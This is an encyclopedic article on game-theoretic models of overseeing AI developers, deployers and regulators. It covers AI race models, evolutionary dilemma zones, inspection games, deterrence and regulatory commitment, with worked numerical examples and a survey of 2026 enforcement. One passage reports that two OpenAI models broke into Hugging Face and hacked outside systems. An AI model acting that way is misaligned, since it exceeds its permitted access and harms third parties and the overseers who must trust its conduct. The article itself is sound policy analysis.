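# Game-theoretic models of the oversight of AI developers, deployers and regulators

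## Who oversees AI developers, and how a game describes it

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Since the early 2010s, researchers have applied it to the oversight of artificial intelligence. They ask whether the firms that build AI systems will follow safety rules, and whether regulators, the public bodies that set those rules, will enforce them. A developer, meaning a firm that trains a general-purpose AI model, gains from speed, and the regulator sees only part of what it does. Each acts on what it expects the other to do, so a developer that expects an inspection soon behaves differently from one that expects none.

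To describe oversight as a game, a researcher specifies who the players are, what each can do and what each knows. The researcher also gives each player a payoff for every outcome, a number that represents how good the outcome is for that player. The next step is to work out which combinations of choices are stable, meaning that no player could do better by changing only their own choice.

### The players

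Developers, which some papers call "creators", decide how much to test a model, when to release it and what to tell outsiders. Deployers are firms that adapt a developer's model for a particular use, such as sorting medical records, and offer it to customers. A deployer rarely knows much about how the developer trained the model, but it sees where the model fails, so it has something to report. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a dedicated channel through which deployers can report the developers whose models they use.

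A regulator is limited by its legal powers and by the staff it has to use them. In the European Union, those powers include demanding documents, getting access to models, ordering fixes to problems, and imposing fines, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026), a law firm's bulletin. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people.

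An auditor is a private or independent body that checks whether a developer or deployer follows the rules. Its main advantage is access to material that isn't public. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic, a leading developer, announced that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic reasoned that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. An auditor can examine that material and publish conclusions, but it needs someone to grant it access and someone to pay for its work.

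Users can only choose whether to adopt an AI system. If they don't, they avoid the harms of a bad system but lose the benefits of a good one. The last player is a rival state, a government whose own firms are in the same race. It can match another country's restraint or exploit it, and no regulator has authority over both countries.

### Overseeing a firm and overseeing a model

A firm oversees an AI model by training it to refuse dangerous requests, testing it for deception and watching what it does in use. The game-theoretic models in this literature concern oversight of the firm itself, which means making sure that the people in charge do these things and act on what they find.

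This second job would be necessary even if engineers could make a model do exactly what its developer wanted. The developer would still choose what to use the model for, how long to test the next one and whether to mention an accident. If managers wanted to cut corners, a perfectly obedient model would not stop them. The regulator would also still need some reason to believe that the model was as well trained as the developer said.

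The distinction has practical support. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every place where the model runs. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo, an evaluator with an interest in wider access, says tests of a finished model could not have caught this because the problem arose much earlier in development. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, relays a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If so, somebody inside the firm had the relevant information,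 and a better test of the model would not have helped much.

### Two developers, one choice

In a simple example with invented numbers but a common structure, two developers, A and B, share a market worth 10. Each chooses "safe", which means doing the full safety work at a cost of 1, or "unsafe", which means skipping it. If both make the same choice, they reach the market together and get 5 each. If only one skips the work, it reaches the market first and gets 8, and the other gets 2. One unsafe system is enough to cause trouble for the whole industry (an accident, lawsuits, frightened customers), at an expected cost of H to each developer. A second unsafe system adds nothing to that cost.

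With H = 2 the payoffs are as follows, A's first and B's second.

| | B safe | B unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **A safe** | 4, 4 | −1, 6 |
| **A unsafe** | 6, −1 | 3, 3 |

If B is safe, A gets 4 from being safe and 6 from being unsafe. If B is unsafe, A gets −1 from being safe and 3 from being unsafe. Being unsafe is therefore A's dominant strategy, meaning it is better whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both end up unsafe and get 3 each, although each would get 4 if both were safe. This outcome is the table's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only its own. A game with this structure is called a prisoner's dilemma.

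Now make the shared trouble worse, with H = 5.

| | B safe | B unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **A safe** | 4, 4 | −4, 3 |
| **A unsafe** | 3, −4 | 0, 0 |

If B is safe, A now does best to be safe as well, since 4 beats 3. If B is unsafe, A still does best to be unsafe, since 0 beats −4. The harm will happen anyway, so A may as well keep its share of the market. There are two Nash equilibria, one with both developers safe and one with both unsafe. This is a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, after two hunters who can bring down a stag together but will each settle for a hare if they doubt the other. If A thinks B will be safe with probability p, then "safe" gives A an average of 8p − 4 and "unsafe" gives 3p. Safe is better only when p is above 0.8, so a developer that is 75% sure its rival will be safe will still choose to be unsafe.

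The two games call for different remedies. In the trust dilemma, it can be enough for an auditor to show each developer credibly that the other is doing the safety work. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same information doesn't help and may do harm, because a safe rival is the one worth overtaking, so someone has to change the payoffs. A fine of more than 4, certain to be imposed on every unsafe developer, would make "safe" the dominant strategy in the first table. A fine between 2 and 4 would turn that game into a trust dilemma, where both developers being unsafe is still an equilibrium.

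The value of H determines which game the developers are in. In this example, they face a prisoner's dilemma when H is between 1 and 4 and a trust dilemma when it is above 4. Below 1, the two developers are better off both being unsafe, and the conflict is between them and everybody else. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) gives a reason to think H could be large: many of the most severe risks of advanced AI may fall first on its own developers and immediate users, whereas nuclear powers are less exposed to accidents with their own arsenals. A large H would make the trust dilemma more likely. But developers act on the H they believe in, which leaves out harm to strangers that they never have to pay for, and a management that thinks an accident unlikely will act as if the first table applied.

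Repeating the game can also change the outcome. Suppose the developers in the first table play with no known last round, and each stays safe until the other cheats and is unsafe from then on. If both stay safe, each gets 4 every round. A developer that cheats gets 6 once and 3 in every later round, so cheating brings no gain if the chance of another round is at least two in three. If both know which round is the last, cooperation fails because neither has a reason to stay safe in that round, so neither has one in the round before it, and so on back to the first.

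### Order, chance and ignorance

In the tables, both developers choose at the same moment. Often one player moves first, and game theorists then solve the game by backward induction, which starts from the last move. Suppose a regulator threatens to order any unsafe model off the market. Once the model is out, the regulator's payoff is -3 if it gives the order, because of lawsuits and angry users, and -2 if it leaves the model up. The developer can predict that the regulator will leave the model up, so it releases the model. "The regulator threatens and the developer complies" is still a Nash equilibrium, because if the developer believes the threat and complies, the regulator never has to carry it out. But it is not a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a stricter standard which requires that every threat or promise be worth carrying out when the time comes.

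The regulator lacks commitment, the ability to fix its strategy in advance so that others respond to it. A statute that made withdrawal automatic would provide that commitment. The player who commits is called the Stackelberg leader, and *A Game-Theoretic Framework for AI Governance* (Zhang, Yue and Fang, 2022) bases its account of regulators and AI firms on this idea. The leader picks the rule that works best given how the follower will respond, which the paper calls "the best response to the best response". Leading brings no advantage in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss. But a regulator also wants useful innovation, so its game with firms is not zero-sum and the order of moves matters. If an indifferent follower does what the leader prefers, as is usually assumed, the leader does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium of the game without a leader.

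A regulator sometimes does best by inspecting at random. If it never inspects, developers cheat, and if it always inspects, they comply and most of the inspections are wasted. Choosing at random with fixed probabilities is called a mixed strategy. Suppose that skipping a test saves a developer 1, and that an inspection would uncover this and lead to a penalty of 5. If the regulator inspects one time in five, the expected penalty equals the saving, and if it inspects more often, the developer does better by complying.

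All this assumes that an inspection reveals what the inspector needs to know. Much of the difficulty in AI oversight comes from hidden information. The regulator may not know what the developer did, such as whether it ran the tests, or what the developer knows, such as what the tests showed. For example, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao Ya, 2026), Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's rapporteur on the EU's AI law, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post.

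Hidden information also causes trouble when one body (the agent) does a job for another (the principal). In this principal-agent problem, the agent has aims of its own and the principal cannot watch everything it does. Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024) point out in *Trust AI Regulation?* that a government that leaves enforcement to private audit firms saves money but then depends on firms that want to make a profit. Those firms may find it cheaper to appear busy than to audit thoroughly.

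Finally, players may not calculate at all. In evolutionary game theory they copy whoever seems to be doing better, so a careless developer that prospers finds imitators. Alalawi and colleagues set up populations of users, developers and regulators in which, from time to time, one player A compares its payoff $f_A$ with the payoff $f_B$ of another player B in the same population, and adopts B's strategy with probability

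$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(f_B-f_A)}}$$

β measures how strongly payoff differences influence whether one player copies another. At β = 0, a player copies a neighbour half the time, regardless of payoffs. At β = 1, a player copies a neighbour who earns 2 more about 88% of the time. Researchers like the method because it doesn't require players to be fully rational or fully informed. It fits a large population of users better than it fits the few firms that build the most advanced models.

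### Which moves exist in late 2026

Some of these moves are available today, and others have only been proposed. In the EU, binding powers over developers took effect on 2 August 2026, and the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, sent its first formal information requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler (2026), in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In the United States, three states, California, New York and Illinois, have laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's law, SB 53, lets developers design their own safety practices and has government bodies verify their claims. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, trace this approach to an earlier state report. California does not require developers to accept audits, as Moses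 (2026) notes in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*. Compulsory outside oversight and emergency shutdown powers are so far only recommendations, described in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). At the federal level, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a one-page voluntary pact that Basu sums up as self-policing. Outside evaluators work with the big developers, but largely by invitation. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, cites reports that the two companies would not let the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, try their new models. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, also found open questions about the evaluators' independence and the state of their science.

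### How the literature grew

The modelling began in 2013, when Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman described a race in which teams skimp on safety to build advanced AI first. Evolutionary game theorists then studied when regulating the race would help. These models were mainly about the competitors. In 2022, Zhang and colleagues put the regulator at the centre, as a player with its own objective. They believed they were the first to analyse AI governance with game theory, although the race models had come earlier.

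In 2024, Alalawi and colleagues described the literature on AI races as small and said it had not examined how different kinds of regulation affect both users' trust and firms' compliance. Their own model gave regulators a reason to shirk. *Trust or Check?* (2026) instead lets users monitor the systems they rely on, and finds that developers tend to provide safe systems when monitoring requires few resources and punishment is meaningful. However, it models the regulator only as the size of the punishment. *The Two Genie Game* (2026) studies governance built on audits. Its references suggest how far the field has spread, and include papers on auditors' incentives, on when to trust a machine over repeated encounters, and on language models that play the regulation game themselves. Much of the paper's mathematics comes with proofs in Lean, a program that checks each logical step, though a few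 results still rest on stated hypotheses. Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from the assumptions, but whether real developers and regulators behave as those assumptions require has to be tested separately.

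## Why competition leads developers to skip safety work

Race models start from the problem in the two-developer example, that a developer that does its safety work can lose to one that skips it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) calls this mechanism familiar and focuses on its size. The models disagree more about when the pressure to skip safety work is greatest, which affects whom a regulator should worry about.

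### The highest score wins

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and some maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. With probability s the winner's AI works and the winner gets 1. Otherwise there is a disaster and every team gets 0. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

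Suppose that all the teams know each other's capabilities, and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by a gap Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can win only by going slightly below s − Δ, which gives it a payoff of about s − Δ. If it accepts second place, it gets (1 − e)s. It therefore stays behind as long as

$$(1-e)s \ge s-\Delta, \qquad\text{which means}\qquad s \le \frac{\Delta}{e}.$$

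The leader chooses the highest safety level that doesn't let the runner-up overtake it, which is Δ/e, or 1 if the gap Δ is larger than e.

With a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.25, so the chance of disaster is 75%. If the leader chose 0.5 instead, the runner-up would overtake, because its payoff would be almost 0.3 for overtaking and only 0.1 for holding back. In equilibrium the leader's payoff is 0.25 and the runner-up's is 0.05. If both were completely safe, they would receive four times as much, 1 and 0.2, but neither can bring about that outcome alone.

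By the same formula, halving enmity to 0.4 doubles the leader's safety. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, studied one way to reduce enmity, in which firms promise in advance to give away part of any enormous profits. Firms then mind losing less, because the winner keeps less. Suppose firms pledge half the prize to causes they like nearly as much as their own profits (on the enmity scale, money going to those causes counts as 0.2). Enmity then falls from 0.8 to about 0.44, and the leader's safety rises from 0.25 to 0.45. The weak point is enforcement, since a firm that has just won such a race may be powerful enough to break its promise.

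### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average chance of disaster when each team's capability is random. Their formulas give the following results for e = 1 and μ = 2.

| | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team knows any capability, even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Each team knows only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Every team knows every capability | 42% | 67% |

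Adding teams raises the risk in every row, with one exception in the middle row. A team that knows nothing about capabilities expects to win one race in n, where n is the number of teams. Only the winner's shortcuts matter, so with more rivals a team's shortcuts are less likely to matter, but each one improves its chances of winning by as much as before. When everything is public, adding teams narrows the gap between the top two, which lowers safety. The exception occurs when capabilities are private and μ is large, meaning that skill counts for much more than shortcuts. Extra teams then make the race safer, because only weak teams take shortcuts and a weak team seldom wins against many others. At μ = 10, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%.

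A less expected result is that knowing about capabilities can increase the risk. If each team knows only its own capability, a reckless team wins only when all the teams happen to be weak. If capabilities are public, a reckless team can win whenever the top two are close, which happens more often. With two teams and μ = 10, the risk is about 10% with public information and 1% with private. The order can reverse when enmity and μ are both low. When both are 0.5, the risk is 67% with public information and 78% with private. The risk when teams know no capabilities, not even their own, is never higher than in either of these cases.

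A regulator that wanted developers to publish their progress might find this discouraging. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replied that the result depends on the best score winning for certain. They added luck. If $k_A$ and $k_B$ are the scores of two rival states, A wins with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-m(k_A-k_B)\right)}.$$

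The number m measures how decisive a lead is. A developer with a lead of 0.2 wins 55% of the time at m = 1, 77% at m = 6 and 98% at m = 20. The original race is the case in which m is infinite.

Public information becomes safer than private information once luck has enough influence on who wins the race. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with an enmity of 0.9, the switch comes at m = 6. When luck matters little, rivals who know they are level cut safety sharply, because a small lead in performance will decide the winner. When luck matters more, a small lead helps less, so both become more careful. Rivals who know they are far apart compete less whether or not luck matters. Private information lacks these benefits, since a weak competitor still takes risks without knowing whether it needs to.

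Emery-Xu and colleagues cite historical cases of races spurred by both false and accurate information. In the 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its stock of long-range missiles. The United States believed it was behind and built 40 by 1961, when the Soviet Union had only 4. Sputnik showed publicly that the two countries were close in space technology, and an American satellite followed within four months. These cases illustrate the mechanism but don't test it, and m is hard to measure. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that m is high when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one. If progress in AI comes mainly from scaling up known methods, the earlier, more pessimistic result may apply.

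In another version of the model, the loser's system can cause a disaster as well as the winner's. Each competitor then controls less of the total risk, and all of them invest less in safety. This version seems closer to the AI industry, where the second-best developer also releases its models.

### Waiting, and the desperate laggard

In these races, everyone chooses once. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two rival states that can wait and learn. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge about a technology and may move up a level in any period. It can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or hold off. A state at the top level can deploy with no risk of disaster. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing the race lowers the loser's payoff by e, which is less than 1.

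The risk here can be higher when one developer lags than when the race is close. The danger comes from a hostile laggard that is just capable enough to win by deploying early. It has no safer version to fall back on, so it deploys its best system despite the risk. If it catches up, it can deploy an equally powerful system with a margin of safety, and the overall risk falls. A laggard with little chance of winning gives up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) has since studied how people behave in such a position in the laboratory.

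Better safety technology can also increase the total risk. In one of the numerical examples, with e = 0.3, both states deploy their most powerful version at every stage if each attempt carries less than about a 17% chance of disaster. Between 17% and 20% the laggard holds off, and above 20% the leader waits as well. Reducing the danger from 21% to 16% would therefore lead both states to deploy, and the total risk would rise. A larger improvement would avoid this, since risk falls steadily once the technology is safe enough for everyone to use. Lowering enmity never increases the risk in this model, so that recommendation is more robust to the change of assumptions than advice about closing or widening gaps.

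### Splitting an industry among more firms

Developers also have limited budgets, so spending more on speed leaves less for safety. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between the two while racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. In the model, when the industry's total resources stay fixed but are divided among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

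When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. An example with invented numbers shows how this can be rational. Five firms race, success is worth 20 to the winner, and there is a 0.3 probability of a catastrophe, which means a loss of 100 for every firm. Achieving AGI therefore has an expected value of 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 100 = −16 for the winner. But if one firm quits and the other four continue at the same risk, the quitter's expected payoff is −30. Staying in gives it a one-in-five chance of a prize worth 14 on average, which raises its expected payoff to −27.2. Dziuda likewise explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a firm suffers the catastrophe whether or not it takes part, so it may as well try to win. A chief executive can therefore build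 AI while warning about it and asking for regulation, without being a hypocrite.

The critical number of firms also matters for policy on computing power. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. Below the critical number, they can also make AGI safer, because firms put some of the extra resources into precautions. Above it, more resources can make AGI less safe. A cap on computing power could therefore do harm in an industry with few firms and good in one with many. Mergers look attractive in this model, although competition usually benefits customers in other ways.

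Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) found in *AI Safety and Competition* that competition can make firms deploy AI too early or too late. Firms may rush to gain a first-mover advantage, or wait so that a rival bears the expense of discovering what goes wrong. They are more likely to deploy too early when their technologies are similar.

### The dilemma zone

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses evolutionary game theory to study when a race between AI developers needs a regulator. The race has W steps. A SAFE developer pays for precautions and completes one step per round. An UNSAFE developer spends nothing on precautions and completes s steps per round, but with probability $p_r$ it suffers a setback that wipes out its gains. Developers earn a little from the market in each round, and the first to finish wins a prize B. Developers who tie for first split the prize.

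Consider a short race, where the prize dwarfs everything else. With W = 100 and B = 10,000, for instance, the prize is worth 100 per round while the whole market pays 4. The small terms then drop out. Measured in units of B/W, a developer's average payoff per round is:

| | Rival SAFE | Rival UNSAFE |
|---|---|---|
| **SAFE** | 1/2 | 0 |
| **UNSAFE** | $(1-p_r)s$ | $(1-p_r)s/2$ |

The factor s appears because an unsafe developer finishes in fewer rounds. Developers as a group do better if all are safe when 1/2 is more than $(1-p_r)s/2$, which means

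$$p_r > 1-\frac{1}{s}.$$

What they will actually do depends on which strategy spreads. In a large population, safe behaviour has the advantage if it earns more against a rival who is equally likely to be safe or unsafe (game theorists call such a strategy risk-dominant). Adding up each row of the table, this requires 1/2 to be more than $(1-p_r)(s+s/2)$, so

$$p_r > 1-\frac{1}{3s}.$$

The dilemma zone lies between these two values. Developers there would be better off if they were all safe, but they become unsafe by copying successful developers. If shortcuts make a developer 1.5 times as fast, the zone runs from $p_r$ = 0.33 to 0.78. At $p_r$ = 0.6, a developer gets 0.6 by being unsafe against a safe rival, 0.5 if both are safe and 0.3 if both are unsafe, which is a prisoner's dilemma. Above 0.67, the game becomes a trust dilemma, because a developer no longer gains by being unsafe against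 a safe rival. Unsafe behaviour still spreads until 0.78, because a developer gets nothing if it is the only safe one.

Above the zone, fear of a setback keeps developers safe without regulation. Han and colleagues warn of over-regulation below it. At $p_r$ = 0.2, two unsafe developers get 0.6 each and two safe ones get 0.5 each, so forcing both to be safe cuts their income by a sixth and delays the technology.

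That warning needs caution because the model includes only developers' payoffs. Suppose that every dollar a developer loses in a setback comes with h dollars of harm to people outside the race. Safety is then better for everyone collectively when $p_r$ exceeds (1 − 1/s)/(1 + h). With s = 1.5 and h = 9, the lower edge of the zone falls from 33% to about 3%. Han and colleagues tested a version in which a disaster also hurts the safe rival, and the boundaries for a short race did not change. But that rival was already about to lose the race, so a disaster could barely reduce its payoff. For a technology whose accidents could hurt millions of bystanders, the range in which regulation is excessive would be much narrower than in their figures.

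Over-regulation is a more natural worry in a long race, where the prize is so distant that developers rely on income from the market and speed hardly matters. Han and colleagues include developers that start out safe and then copy their rival's last move, and these do well in a long race. With a market worth 4 per round, precautions costing 1 and no chance of detection, they hold off unsafe developers once $p_r$ passes 0.25, although developers as a group would earn more by taking risks until $p_r$ reaches 0.5. Between those two values, developers take more precautions than is best for their income, and stricter monitoring lowers that income further.

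More competitors widen the dilemma zone. With five teams instead of two, its upper edge in a short race rises from 0.78 to 0.94, because a single unsafe team can beat all the safe ones. Unequal connections between developers can shrink the zone. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) simulated networks in which a few developers compete with many others while most compete with only a few. Unsafe behaviour became much less common in these networks, but barely changed on a regular grid, where every developer has the same number of rivals. The paper suggests concentrating on the best-connected developers, because the rest will copy them.

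### Who is missing from these races

The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose only once, so they can't respond to each other. Han's developers can copy a rival's last move, but they don't plan ahead. In a short race, a safe developer that reacts after one round is already behind. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) shows that firms that watch each other and adjust can sometimes slow down together.

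Both models also leave out deployers. In Han's race, the market pays a fixed amount each round, and customers avoid an unsafe product only in a round when somebody exposes it. No hospital or bank in the model compares two developers' safety records before signing a contract. If customers paid more for safety, developers would gain less by skipping it, but neither model includes that pressure.

Neither model includes a regulator that makes choices. *Racing to the Precipice* has no inspections. Han and colleagues give unsafe developers a fixed probability of detection, but nobody in their model decides how thoroughly to inspect or pays for inspections. A detected developer loses only its market income for that round, which is tiny compared with the prize in a short race. The detection probability therefore appears in neither boundary of the dilemma zone, and even certain detection would change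 almost nothing unless the penalty also applied to the prize.

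## Inspections, fines and liability

Developers in Han and colleagues' model of an AI race have little reason to fear an inspector. A regulator can change this by catching more violations or penalizing each one more heavily. The theory of law enforcement covers how these two measures combine, and it is older and better developed than any work specific to AI.

### When a fine is large enough

*Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968) treats breaking the law as an economic choice. A person commits an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from spending the same time and money elsewhere. Becker meant this to cover tax evasion and other white-collar offences as well as robbery, and it probably describes companies better than it does robbers.

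Suppose that a violation gains a firm G, that the fine is F, and that the detection probability p is the chance that somebody both discovers the violation and proves it. In Becker's formula, a caught offender keeps the gain and pays the fine. The violation then brings in G − pF on average, so a firm that cares only about average profit complies when

$$p \ge \frac{G}{F}.$$

If the fine for a violation is smaller than the gain from it, no probability of detection is high enough to deter a firm. Even a firm that expects to be fined every time still profits, so it will go ahead and treat the fine as a business expense.

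If the law also takes away the gain, the violation brings in (1 − p)G − pF, and the firm complies when

$$p \ge \frac{G}{G+F}.$$

For a gain of 10, the detection probability has to reach the following levels.

| Fine | Caught firm keeps the gain | Caught firm loses the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | No level is enough | 67% |
| 40 | 25% | 20% |
| 90 | 11% | 10% |

Taking away the gain from a violation matters most when the fine is small, but it is hard to do completely with an AI developer. Even if a regulator orders a model off the market, some customers who switched to it will stay with the developer, which also keeps whatever it learned from their use.

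Becker pointed out that a fine costs society almost nothing beyond the expense of collecting it, because someone else receives what the offender pays, whereas detection requires paid staff. A regulator can therefore save money by inspecting rarely and fining heavily. If a risk-neutral firm keeps a gain of 10 from a violation even when caught, a 1% chance of a fine of 1,000 deters it as well as a 50% chance of a fine of 20. But the firm may be unable to pay 1,000, and it may not be risk-neutral. Becker showed that offenders who like risk respond more to a rise in the probability of detection than to an equal percentage rise in the fine, while those who dislike risk respond more to the fine. If the people who run AI companies like risk, frequent inspections with smaller fines will deter them better than rare inspections with very large ones.

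### When the inspector is also a player

So far the detection probability has been a fixed number. In practice, an inspector decides whether a visit is worth the effort, which depends on how likely a violation seems. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) defines an inspection game as a model in which an inspector verifies that another party follows legal rules. Researchers have used such games to study arms control, tax audits, fare-dodging and pollution.

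Suppose a firm gains 10 from an undetected violation, but being caught leaves it 40 worse off than if it had complied. An inspection lowers the regulator's payoff by 1 and always uncovers any violation. A missed violation lowers the regulator's payoff by 20. The regulator's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Firm complies | Firm violates |
|---|---|---|
| **Regulator inspects** | −1, 0 | −1, −40 |
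| **Regulator doesn't inspect** | 0, 0 | −20, 10 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable here, so the only equilibrium is in mixed strategies, where each player randomizes with probabilities that leave the other nothing to gain by switching.

If p is the probability of an inspection, the firm is indifferent between complying and violating when 10(1 − p) = 40p, so the regulator inspects 20% of the time. If q is the probability of a violation, the regulator is indifferent when the cost of an inspection equals the expected harm from skipping it, or 1 = 20q, so the firm violates 5% of the time. On average, the regulator loses 1 and the firm gets 0. Since real firms don't choose at random, a more natural reading is that many similar firms differ a little in ways that only they know, and about one in twenty finds a violation worthwhile.

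If the penalty rises from 40 to 90, the regulator can cut its inspection rate from 20% to 10% and still keep the firm indifferent between complying and violating. The firm still violates 5% of the time, because neither the cost of an inspection nor the harm from a missed violation has changed. With fewer inspections, undetected violations rise from 4% to 4.5% of the time.

Tsebelis (2014), in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, first printed in 1989, argues that it is a mistake to expect a heavier penalty to reduce violations, and calls the mistake the Robinson Crusoe fallacy. A driver deciding whether to speed faces police officers who are also deciding what to do, whereas the chance of rain doesn't depend on whether anyone carries an umbrella. *Penalty has no Impact on Crime* (Tsebelis, 1990) applied the argument to crime generally. *Penalty and Crime* (Tsebelis, 1993) got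 the same result from two further models, one in which the police and the public each lack information about the other and one in which they have more choices.

The result depends on the regulator being able to inspect as often as it wants. If its staff can inspect only 15% of the time and the penalty is 40, a violation brings the firm 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 40 = 2.5 on average, so the firm always violates. With a penalty of 90, inspecting 10% of the time is enough, so the shortage of staff no longer matters and violations fall from 100% to 5%. A regulator with a few dozen employees and a new, technically difficult job may well be this short of staff, in which case a heavier penalty is useful.

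A regulator that isn't short of staff can reduce violations by making inspections cheaper. If the cost falls from 1 to 0.5, for example because developers must keep test records in a standard form, the violation rate falls from 5% to 2.5%. The rate in this simple game also depends on the regulator's motives. If inspections still cost 1 but the regulator minded a missed violation only half as much, the rate would double from 5% to 10%.

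### Announcing the inspection rate in advance

If the regulator can commit to an inspection rate, announces one slightly above 20% and is believed, the firm does best by always complying. The regulator then loses about 0.2 on average, all of it from inspections, compared with 1 in the equilibrium without commitment. Commitment also makes a heavier penalty useful. With a penalty of 90, the regulator can announce a rate slightly above 10% and lose about 0.1.

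*Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) describes this kind of leadership as a natural fit for inspection problems. The promise is hard to keep, because once every firm complies, each visit looks like a waste of money, and an official with a tight budget will be inclined to skip it. If firms notice, they go back to breaking the rules. A law could remove the temptation by requiring the regulator to draw lots in public and visit whichever firm is drawn.

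Inspections can also miss violations or raise false alarms, and *Inspector Leadership Games* (1992) models both errors. Suppose that an inspection catches 80% of violations and wrongly finds 5% of innocent firms in violation, which then pay the fine of 40. Compliance becomes less attractive because honest firms are sometimes fined too. The regulator has to inspect at least 26% of the time to deter violations, compared with 25% if there were no false alarms. The difference is small, but it grows quickly as tests become less reliable. If half of innocent firms failed inspection, the regulator would have to inspect half the time. Evaluations of AI models that give different results on different days would therefore weaken deterrence.

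Zhang and colleagues use the same idea of leadership to ask whether firms or regulators should lead. In their framework, the firm chooses how to invest in, develop and release AI to maximise its return, which depends on how the AI performs and what the rules cost the firm. The regulator chooses rules and standards to minimise risk. They propose that firms lead in ordinary civil uses, such as recommending products to shoppers, where mistakes do little harm and regulators can't foresee how the technology will develop. Regulators would lead in military uses, in safety-critical uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, and for any system above some threshold of capability.

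Zhang and colleagues don't solve their model for an equilibrium, but the inspection game illustrates how much it can matter who leads. If the firm leads, it can commit to violating just under 5% of the time, so that the regulator finds inspections not quite worthwhile and carries out none. The firm earns about 0.5 and the regulator loses about 1. If the regulator leads, the firm earns 0 and the regulator loses 0.2. In this example, letting the firm lead means tolerating a low but steady rate of violations, which is much easier to accept for shopping recommendations than for a system that could help somebody make a weapon.

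The framework also allows the leader to offer rewards. If a firm that passes an inspection gets something worth 12.5 to it, such as quicker approval of its next product, the necessary inspection rate falls from 20% to 16%. This is worthwhile if the regulator can provide the reward easily, but a poor trade if it has to pay cash.

### Limited visits

Regulators often have a fixed number of inspections for the year. In the game that von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, analyses, an inspector has m visits to spread over n periods. The firm sees every visit and can count how many are left. The inspector discovers a violation only by visiting in the period when it happens, and the game then ends. If the penalty is b times the gain from a violation, the inspector should visit in the current period with probability

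$$\frac{s(n-1,\,m-1)}{s(n,m)}, \qquad\text{where}\qquad s(n,m)=\sum_{i=0}^{m}\binom{n}{i}\,b^{\,m-i}.$$

This formula comes from a version in which the inspector loses exactly what the firm gains, although von Stengel extends the analysis to other payoffs.

With four quarters, one visit and a penalty of four times the gain from a violation, the inspector visits in the first quarter with probability 1/8. If the visit is still unused, the probability is 1/7 in the second quarter, 1/6 in the third and 1 in the fourth, so the visit has a 5/8 chance of coming in the last quarter. The inspector usually waits because after an early visit the firm knows that the rest of the year is safe. A firm that plans one violation still expects to net 3/8 of the gain. A second visit cuts this to 3/38, or about 8%.

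The inspector usually doesn't know whether the firm plans one violation or several, or whether it has already got away with some, but the inspection schedule is the same regardless. If the inspector can commit to the schedule, the firm obeys the law until no visits are left.

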